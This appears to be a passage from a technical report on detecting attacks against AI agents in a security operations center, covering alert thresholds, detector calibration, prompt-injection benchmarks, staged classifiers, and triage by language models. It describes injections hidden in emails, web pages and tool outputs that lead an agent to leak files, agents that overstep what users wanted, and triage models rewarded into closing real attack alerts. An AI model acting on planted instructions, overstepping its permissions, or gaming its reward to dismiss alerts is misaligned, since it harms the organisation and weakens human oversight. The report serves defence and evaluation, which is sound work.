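p > c / L

If an investigation costs $50 and would avert a $50,000 loss from a real attack, the team should investigate when the probability of an attack is above 0.1%. The $50,000 counts only the loss that the investigation would avert, which may be much less than the total damage. For example, if a supplier has already opened a leaked price file, an investigation can't undo that, though it may prevent the next leak.

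At a false positive rate of 1%, investigating a day's alerts costs about $500,000 and averts $450,000 in losses, so the company would do slightly better to ignore them all. At 0.01%, investigating them costs $5,450 and averts the same losses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring every signal makes the system useless.

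The second figure assumes a better detector that still catches 90% of attacks. If the team instead gets to 0.01% by raising the threshold on its old detector, it will probably catch fewer. If it catches 40%, it spends $5,200 to avert $200,000 in losses, which is much better than before but may not be the best it can do.

The team should choose the threshold by looking at the extra alerts it would get from lowering it slightly, rather than at the average alert. For example, assume each alert costs $50 and each attack caught averts $50,000 in losses. If a small step down adds 500 alerts and catches one more attack, it is worth taking because the alerts cost only $25,000. If the next step adds 2,000 alerts and catches one more attack, the alerts cost $100,000, so the team should stop before it.

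### Limited attention and uncertain losses

The rule treats $50 as the full cost of an investigation, but that is only true when an analyst is free. Five analysts who spend half an hour on each alert can handle 80 a day. If 109 arrive, investigating one means leaving another, which might be the real attack. A team in this position should rank alerts by probability times loss and work down the list as far as it can, so in practice the size of the team sets the threshold.

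False alarms also make people worse at spotting real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power plants and similar settings suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't security analysts and had nothing of their own at stake, so SOC analysts would probably do better, but they could tire in the same way.

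Teams usually have to guess the loss from an attack. The rule gives a threshold of 1% for a $5,000 loss and 0.01% for a $500,000 loss. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $5,000 and the tenth costs $500,000. The average loss is then $54,500, nearly all of it from the rare large case. A team that used the typical loss of $5,000 instead of the average would set its threshold about eleven times too high.

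### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that one in five actions scored 0.2 is hostile. Developers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group actions by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of hostile actions, and average the absolute differences, giving larger groups more weight.

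A detector that is well calibrated on its test set can be badly calibrated in deployment because attacks are so much rarer there. Suppose half of the test events were attacks, and nine out of ten events with a score of 0.9 were hostile. The company's traffic contains about 100,000 harmless actions for each hostile one, so the odds that an event with the same score is hostile are 9 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.009%. That is well below the 0.1% needed to justify an investigation, which would require a score of about 0.99. This correction assumes that real attacks and harmless actions look like those in the test.

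When attacks are rare, a low calibration error can also hide the failures that matter most. If a program gave all million actions a score of zero, its calibration error would be 0.001%, but it would catch nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a test that included 60 attacks hidden in harmless-looking documents. One version of Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, had a calibration error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

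Biswas tested three detectors on several kinds of attack, each at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks almost always had scores close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

Developers often correct a detector with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the probabilities but keeps the events in the same order, so it can't rank an attack above a harmless event that scored higher. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of two detectors, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 the detectors still flagged 38% and 47% of the harmless prompts that were hardest to tell from attacks.

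*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that some detectors ranked attacks well overall but did poorly when the limit on false positives was strict, and suggests poor calibration as the reason. But if a team sets its threshold by the false positive rate, temperature scaling won't improve detection at that rate. The detector has to rank more attacks above harmless inputs, which takes better training or more information.

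An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate filters for unsafe content, but their confidence estimates were less reliable. Training a model to state probabilities doesn't guarantee calibration either. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it for calibrated decisions. Its calibration error was 0.54, about the same as the 0.57 of a Prompt Guard 2 model after temperature scaling. Attacks made up 88% of that test, so neither figure applies to ordinary traffic, but a SOC still has to check calibration on its own data.

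### When the scores shift

A threshold of 0.80 applies to only one version of a detector. If the provider updates the model, the same actions may get higher or lower scores, and the number of alerts can rise or fall sharply even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. Updates to the harness can have the same effect because they change the text that the detector reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removed the field names from an agent's tool results, leaving only the values. One detector's false positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu changed the label from "other" to "tool_result", Sheltron's false positive rate on one benchmark fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

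Before switching to a new version of the detector, the SOC should run the old and new versions on the same stored actions and then choose a new threshold. This catches a sudden shift in scores, but not a slow change in what the agents do. It also does not remove the variation in a detector that gives different verdicts on the same action from run to run.

The stored sample of harmless actions has to be large. *PVDetector* (2026) set thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, so each threshold depended on one or two of them. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. For a system that handles a million actions a day, that range means 300 to 54,000 false alerts daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a team would need about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms.

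### Published error rates

Error rates for prompt-injection detectors vary so much between tests that a SOC can't simply put the rate from one test into the precision formula. *PromptShield* (2025) tested the first version of Meta's detector at its default threshold, and the detector caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. Meta's own evaluation had reported 71% and 1%.

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the output of agents' tools. To get harmless examples, Liu repeated the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a model or an attacker. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of these harmless outputs. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the AgentDojo outputs but would have stopped 69% of the tasks, because a task involves several outputs and one false alarm blocks it.

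A detector can score well on one set of attacks and miss most of another. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA.

Detecting injections in web pages is harder still. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general models but flagged about 14% of the clean pages. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained flagged 1.4% of them, but it had learned from other pages in the same collection, which gave it an advantage similar to PIGuard's on BIPIA.

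| Test | Detector | Harmless and hostile examples | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptShield* | PromptGuard | Its own dataset | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| Liu, BIPIA | PIGuard | 1,200 and 2,435 | 1% | 95.1% |
| Liu, AgentDojo | PIGuard | 585 and 432 | 1% | 2.1% |
| Liu, AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 585 and 432 | 1% | 69.4% |
| Lan and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 5,630 and 41,981 | 1% | 1.2% |
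| Chen and colleagues, HTML pages | GPT-6 Astra | 9,175 and 9,175 | 14.3% | About 97% |
| Chen and colleagues, HTML pages | Their own detector | 9,175 and 9,175 | 1.4% | About 98% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of attacks in one test and 1% in another, by Lan and colleagues, at the same false positive rate. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. Most attacks in Lan and colleagues' test came from BIPIA, and Liu also found that the detector caught only 10% of BIPIA attacks. These rates were all measured on fixed sets of attacks, and they would be lower against adaptive attackers, who revise their text until it gets past a detector.

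In Liu's tests of agents, the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of the τ-bench attacks. It flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alert rate of 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 false alerts a day in the company's traffic. It flagged 0.7% of the harmless outputs in the larger τ-bench sample. A SOC would learn more from running the detector on a few days of its own agents' outputs than from these figures.

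### Lower thresholds for actions that are hard to undo

One remedy follows directly from the cost rule. When an action is harder to undo, stopping it averts a larger loss, so the threshold should be lower. At $50 an investigation, the email assistant might have these thresholds:

| Action | Loss averted | Investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| Move a message to another folder | $500 | 10% |
| Send a file to a known supplier | $50,000 | 0.1% |
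| Delete the only copy of the customer archive | $5 million | 0.001% |

The base rate of hostile actions in the company's traffic is 0.001%. If these deletions are as likely to be hostile as any other action, checking every one of them without a detector would break even.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a simpler version of this idea in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Reading a confidential file can be the first step of a leak even though it changes nothing, so this arrangement depends on the classifier catching the later step that sends the data out.

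### A cheap filter and a second check

A team can also run a cheap detector on every action and a more expensive one on the actions the first flags. Suppose each has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The first flags 9 hostile and about 10,000 harmless actions. Of these, the second flags an average of 8.1 hostile and 100 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, while the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. At ten cents an action, the second detector costs about $1,000 a day, compared with $100,000 if it ran on all the traffic.

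*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂)

Ω is the odds of an attack before any check, which are 10 to 999,990 here. Λ₁ and Λ₂ are each detector's detection rate divided by its false positive rate, and both equal 90 here.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently, so a harmless action that the first flags by mistake is no more likely than any other harmless action to be flagged by the second. If the second check simply repeats the first verdict half of the time, about 5,050 false alerts remain and precision is only 0.17%. *Agentic Security* argues that prompting the same model twice therefore adds delay without adding a second detector.

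Anthropic's measurements suggest this goes too far. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, which use the same model and the same input. The first quickly answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons before it answers.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

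The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second from 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the third from 1,000 synthetic attempts. The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but increased the number of misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on a different set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

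A false positive rate of 0.4% would still send a security operations center 4,000 false alerts per million actions. That rate is tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually tries another way, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A second check can also fail to help. Lan and colleagues sent the cases their detectors were least sure about to GPT-5.5, which they had set to miss as few attacks as possible. To keep misses at or below 1%, they had to send it more than 91.8% of all inputs, and the combined system still flagged over 40% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 could clear hardly any false alarms because, with the same setting, it had flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in an earlier calibration test.

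The two checks are more likely to be independent when they use different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks attempts to get help from Claude with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage, a probe, reads Claude's internal activity, and its second, a separate model, reads the conversation. The scores from these two stages agreed less often than those from two separate models, although all of them had learned from similar data.

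Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. An earlier published system had refused 0.38%, but the paper also lists 0.073% for its own version of the previous generation, so the improvement may be smaller than the 0.38% figure suggests. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system, testers found one serious weakness.

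Large searches for prompt injections also work in stages. Google searched monthly collections of 2 to 3 billion web pages, where even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce at least 200,000 false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, Google first looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million pages that a browser agent's classifier had flagged or that matched simple text patterns. Three models voted on each page, and 5.3% of the pages got enough votes to count as injections.

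Raising an alert when either of two detectors flags an action has the opposite effect. It can catch more attacks, but in *WAInjectBench* (2025) the false positive rate of such a combination was almost the sum of the individual rates. With two detectors at 1% each, the company would get nearly 20,000 false alerts a day.

### Rules that need no score

Some outcomes are serious enough to warrant a check regardless of the detector's score. The SOC could hold every message that sends a file from the price folder to an outside address. That rule would have stopped the leak despite its low score, whatever the cause.

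After comparing its detection rules with the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic, which sells security software, advises teams to watch for access to stored credentials, connections to unusual destinations and changes that let a program keep running, rather than trust everything a known AI tool does. An agent can keep changing its methods, but it still has to use a credential or send data somewhere to do this kind of damage. Elastic does not claim that its rules would catch every method.

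The base-rate argument applies to these rules too. Suppose 200 harmless messages a day carry a file from the price folder to an outside address, along with 4 of the 10 hostile actions. The precision is about 2%, and the team spends $10,200 to prevent $200,000 in losses. The rule is worth having, but it misses the other six attacks and would miss an assistant that pasted the prices into the text of an email.

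SC Media suggests an alert when an agent uses a credential from an unexpected place, calls a tool outside its task, or makes more calls to other services than its delegated authority allows. These rules require a list of what each agent may do, which most organisations don't have. SC Media advises them to start with a manual list of the agents that handle the most important work. It also suggests an alert when an agent's output is more than three standard deviations above its average. This is another threshold on a score, and even if output followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal actions would exceed it, or 1,300 false alerts a day in the company's traffic.

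## What changes when the detector is itself a language model?

If the mail detector had flagged the message with the price file, someone would still have had to decide whether the alert deserved an analyst's time. A SOC can let a language model do that first sorting. Hugging Face's triage model helped expose the July intrusion. Teams also use models to judge whether an agent's action is within its limits, and to draft investigations and response plans.

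A fixed rule, such as one that flags every file sent from the price folder to an outside address, gives the same result each time it checks the same message, and an analyst can read the rule to see why it fired. A language model can consider much more, such as the fact that the supplier asked for a schedule and received prices. But its result for the same message can change from one run to the next, after someone rewords its instructions, or when the provider updates the model. Whoever wrote the text it reviews may also be trying to mislead it.

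### How often verdicts change

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested triage by language models in a simulated company with 200 staff. A second run at temperature zero gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, but with a sample of that size the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. Canale also warns that Gemini 4, one of the two commercial models, is not deterministic at that setting.

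Other tests found more reversals. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines tools that scan skills, which are add-on packages for agents, for malicious content. It cites a report that one tool changed its verdict on 14% of skills across five runs at temperature zero. In its own three runs, the detectors' overall scores barely changed, but two of them often gave different verdicts on the same skill. A SOC that tracks only overall accuracy would not notice these reversals.

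How often a model reverses its own verdict on the same input depends heavily on the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four models compared each pair of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all, so most of its verdicts were stable and a few were close to random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average reversal rate of 13.6% for two small, older OpenAI models on pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality.

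A newer model did better on a task closer to a SOC's. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times for each of 774 agent runs whether the agent had been honest about unfinished work. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. A published disagreement rate can therefore mean either the share of cases with any disagreement (8.9% here) or the share of verdicts in the minority (2.3%).

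Rewording the instructions can also change verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on agents' actions, beyond the changes from simply repeating the run. Between 18% and 43% of the changes under such rewrites were in cases where human labels left little doubt. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra reversals from rewording, so this problem may shrink with better models.

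Switching to another model can greatly change which attacks a detector catches. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested one triage system with several models on the same 300 alerts. The system caught 93% of the attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen and GPT-4.1 produced identical totals but disagreed on two alerts, so a team that replaces its model should compare the verdicts on each alert as well as the totals.

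### Attacks that a model closes

A model can also give the same wrong verdict every time. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. GPT-4.1 was given 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, and had to search the logs and then either close each alert or pass it to an analyst. They tried five common ways of organising this work, and the model missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each one.

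Empty searches explain many of these misses. With one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A search can come back empty because it covered the wrong hour or the wrong machine. If the triage model searches for earlier complaints about the supplier and finds none, such complaints may still exist.

Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the first method's reversals, the model only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

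Canale measured how many whole attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. This is a better measure than the share of alerts closed, because one attack often raises several alerts and an analyst may need only one of them.

| Who decides | False positives left per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| The same model, within fixed limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
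| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would make most SOCs' work far easier. But they also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks the earlier detectors had found. The fixed limits let the model close an alert only if its self-reported confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This restored about a third of the attacks the models had removed.

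### What stated confidence is worth

Limits like these depend partly on the model's stated confidence. Canale used the Brier score to measure how far that confidence can be trusted. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.25. One of the two Gemini models scored 0.25 and the other 0.18.

Canale's small fine-tuned models were worse still, because they output a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, the same number as in all their training examples. A limit of 0.9 therefore blocked nothing, and one of these models closed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, rather than taking it from the model's text, but did not test this.

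Training can also reward a model for closing too many alerts. Canale gave one model a point for closing a false positive and took one away for closing an attack. Sending an attack to review earned half a point, and sending a false positive earned nothing. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending to review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. Under the cost rule, the threshold for investigating the leaked price file was only 0.1%. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts for kinds of attack it had not seen, up from 36%. Canale thinks the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it.

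Research on threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers and their methods, has found similar results. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) found models inconsistent and overconfident on 350 real reports. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which had to name the attackers, flaws and techniques in each report. Their average stated confidence ranged from 80% to more than 90%, but only 5% to 32% of their answers counted as correct. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol showed the same pattern.

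Those accuracy figures make the models look worse than they are. Qian counted an answer as correct only if it was among the main items listed for that incident, and about two-thirds of the wrong answers were names that the report mentioned as background. The models almost never invented anything. Still, a SOC would waste a lot of time if it searched its network for every flaw mentioned as background.

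Qian found a better signal by having a model read each report five times. The answers that recurred most often were more likely to be right. For one model's lists of attackers, half of the most consistent 30% were correct, compared with 32% of all the answers. That helps an analyst decide what to check first, but even the most consistent answers were often wrong.

### Votes and shared errors

If one verdict is unreliable, a natural remedy is to take three and follow the majority. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

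0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. But if all three always fail on the same alerts, accuracy stays at 80% and the team pays for two extra detectors that add nothing.

Running the same model three times often repeats the same mistake. Suppose a model wrongly closes an alert for a real attack in 90% of runs. A single run has a 10% chance of catching the attack, but a majority vote of three runs has only a 2.8% chance. Voting makes the verdict more stable, even when the usual verdict is wrong. When Tsegai and colleagues took the majority of three investigations, they missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for a single quick pass. The three investigations used a different search method from the quick pass, so voting may not explain the whole difference.

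A second model from another family may have learned from different data and fail on different cases. Researchers measure the overlap with the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is then roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found an average correlation between judges of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Leading models can be more correlated than that, even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Each model was right about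 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The majority vote of three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

To apply these figures to the 80% example, assume that the three judges give one shared verdict on a fraction ρ of the alerts and judge the rest independently:

| Error correlation | Majority right | All three wrong |
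|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.34 | 86.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.56 | 84.2% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

The last column matters most to a SOC that closes alerts when its models agree. All three models are wrong on one alert in 125 if their errors are independent, but on about one in nine if the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found shared errors among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others.

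Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models from different companies. A small model is probably more useful to a SOC as a second opinion for deciding which alerts go to a person than as an equal voter.

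### Investigations and response plans

Triage starts from an alert, but some intrusions raise none. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *SecRespond* whether models can find these intrusions too. They broke into ten cloud machines with realistic attacks, saved copies of the disks, and gave each copy to 23 models along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to report what had happened and write a plan to repair the machine.

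The models followed up alerts well but were weak at searching the disk for intrusions that no alert covered. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, had a combined score of 72.4% for detection and planning. On average, the models earned 75.4% of the detection points for the intruder's programs and other direct traces, but 58.8% for the mechanisms that let an intruder return after a restart.

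Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, with a gap of 34.7 points for GPT-5.5. The models tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest. A plan that deletes the malware but leaves the scheduled task that reinstalls it looks sensible to a hurried reader. Three other language models graded the answers for each task, so the scores may contain some of the shared errors described above. Stronger models have also come out since.

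Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, tried to stop a model from proposing steps that sound plausible but don't fit the incident. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for ordinary hardware, on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. During an incident, their software looks up current information about the vulnerabilities and addresses named in the logs. The model then proposes several actions and predicts the outcome of each, and the software picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time.

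On logs from published incidents, this method gave recovery times up to 22% shorter than much larger general models of the time did. Training the model and comparing candidate actions contributed most to this improvement. Hammar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of an invented action. Under certain assumptions, longer planning can make this limit as small as desired. But the same model proposes the actions and predicts their results. If it misidentifies a machine as running Linux, it may propose a Linux command and predict that the command will work, and comparing more candidates won't reveal the mistake.

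### Which alerts a model may close

The safest results come from systems in which a fixed policy first decides which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended design, rare alerts, severe alerts and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. Only the remaining alerts go to Gemini 4. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The model missed none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

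After its perfect score in the first test, the model missed four attacks across three new simulated periods. Even in the first test, it had closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. A leak like the price file might raise only one alert. Canale's simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would see, so the ratio of attacks to false alarms would be much lower in practice.

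A SOC can use its own history to choose which categories of alerts the model may close. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that learns from analysts' past actions which alerts are harmless enough to close. Such a system will also learn the analysts' bad habits, so the SOC should check a sample of past decisions before using them. For the email assistant, the SOC might let the model close alerts about messages without attachments but never those about files from the price folder.

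Closing an alert should also require more evidence than passing it on, because analysts may never look at a closed alert again. Tsegai and colleagues built this rule into their system, AIDA. One model investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third model may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or if the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

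In one case, the investigating model gave 95% confidence that seven logins in three minutes were an attack. The challenger's response was that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and the third model correctly closed the alert. All 31 verdicts that the third model overturned were false alarms like this one. In a smaller test, the investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The drop in misses therefore seems to come mainly from better searching, under instructions to treat an empty search as inconclusive.

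The benchmark also overstates the performance of any system that learns its pattern. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that forwarded only those two types would have beaten AIDA, which caught 218 and also forwarded about 12 harmless alerts. Nobody would know that rule in advance, but a SOC should check whether a simple rule is good enough before it pays about 11 cents an alert for three models. In a second scenario with different attacks, AIDA still caught 19 of 20.

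### Disagreement, audits and records

When models disagree about an alert, it is reasonable to involve a person. If a SOC had closed an alert only when all five simple approaches in Tsegai and colleagues' study agreed that it was harmless, it would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%), compared with at least 40.4% for any single approach. Analysts would have had to read 342 of the 1,247 alerts (27%), compared with at most 14% for any single approach. The SOC can reduce that load by asking for a second opinion only on alerts where a mistake would do serious harm.

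Unanimous mistakes never reach a person this way, so the SOC also has to audit a large random sample of closed alerts. AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts, seven of them wrongly, and an auditor who reread 100 at random would have had only about a 50% chance of finding any of the seven. If one closed alert in 1,000 were an attack, the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 would be under 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, auditors would have to read about 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks.

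Auditors can learn faster by reading more of the alerts where errors are likely, such as new types of alert, alerts on which two runs differed, and alerts from the first days after a model update. They must then weight the results to correct for this oversampling, or the error rate will look too high. They should still sample some confident, routine cases, where shared errors would otherwise stay hidden. A SOC can also plant simulated attacks and count how many the model closes. This measures misses directly, but only for attacks that someone thought to simulate.

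An auditor who asks months later why the model closed an alert can't rely on rerunning the model. The SOC should keep the alert as the model received it, the evidence it retrieved, the searches that returned nothing, the exact policy text, the model version and settings, and every vote, including those that lost. AIDA keeps most of this in a ledger where its models can add entries but can't change old ones. Weng and colleagues propose documenting the judge itself in a "Judge Card" that lists the model version, the number of repeat runs, the rules for reading its answers and the date of the last audit. The SOC should also keep the model's written justification.

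### Human analysts are inconsistent too

People also contradict each other. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which human evaluators of written text disagreed in about 20% of comparisons, a higher rate than for most of the models above. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. If a SOC's tired analysts already close the alerts for a third of real attacks without reading them, a model that misses a third would be no worse and much cheaper.

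Letting the model trigger containment is also faster. When Canale's simulation did this automatically, it contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes. With a simulated human review of every alert, it contained 32, but after a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day instead of 6.

However, people's errors overlap less than models' errors do. On the sentences where Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8, so a second analyst probably adds more than a second model does. A model that misjudges one kind of alert will misjudge it on every shift, but the next analyst may notice an attack that the previous one missed.

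Neither comparison involved security analysts at work, so a SOC needs its own figures. It can give the same closed alerts to two analysts separately, without showing them the model's verdict, and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the alerts, an audit by one analyst can't show that the model is wrong on only 2%.

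## What must be recorded to reconstruct an incident that cannot be repeated?

If the email assistant leaks the price file in 14 of 20 replays, the analyst learns that a leak was likely under those conditions. The analyst still needs records to establish when the real leak happened, which version of the file the supplier received, and what was in the assistant's memory at the time. Because reconstruction relies on records, it works even if the assistant never leaks the file again. Replay needs records too, because an analyst can only restore a context that the harness stored.

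### What to keep

Nobody knows in advance which run will need an investigation, so the harness has to store the evidence for all of them.

| Record | What an investigator can establish about the leak |
|---|---|
| The exact context of each model call | Whether the hidden line was in the context when the assistant chose the file |
| Versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions | Whether an update or an insider's edit came before the leak |
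| Sampling settings, including any seed | Whether a rare output was possible at all |
| Retrieved documents, with their text and version | Whether an outdated index returned the wrong file |
| Changes to memory, with their source | Where a note about the supplier came from |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | Which file the assistant sent, and to whom |
| Refused actions | Whether the assistant got around a limit |
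| Identity and permissions at the time | On whose authority the assistant acted, and whether it was allowed to send the file |

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the passages that entered the agent's context, rather than everything it could have looked up. A list of searchable sources is a poor substitute, because a file search might find thirty documents and the harness might pass on only the first page of five of them.

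*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It calls for a record of any work one agent hands to another, and of memory reads as well as writes, because a planted note affects only the runs that read it. A blocked first attempt is some of the best evidence for telling an uninstructed action from a model error, but refused actions are easy to leave out because nothing happened.

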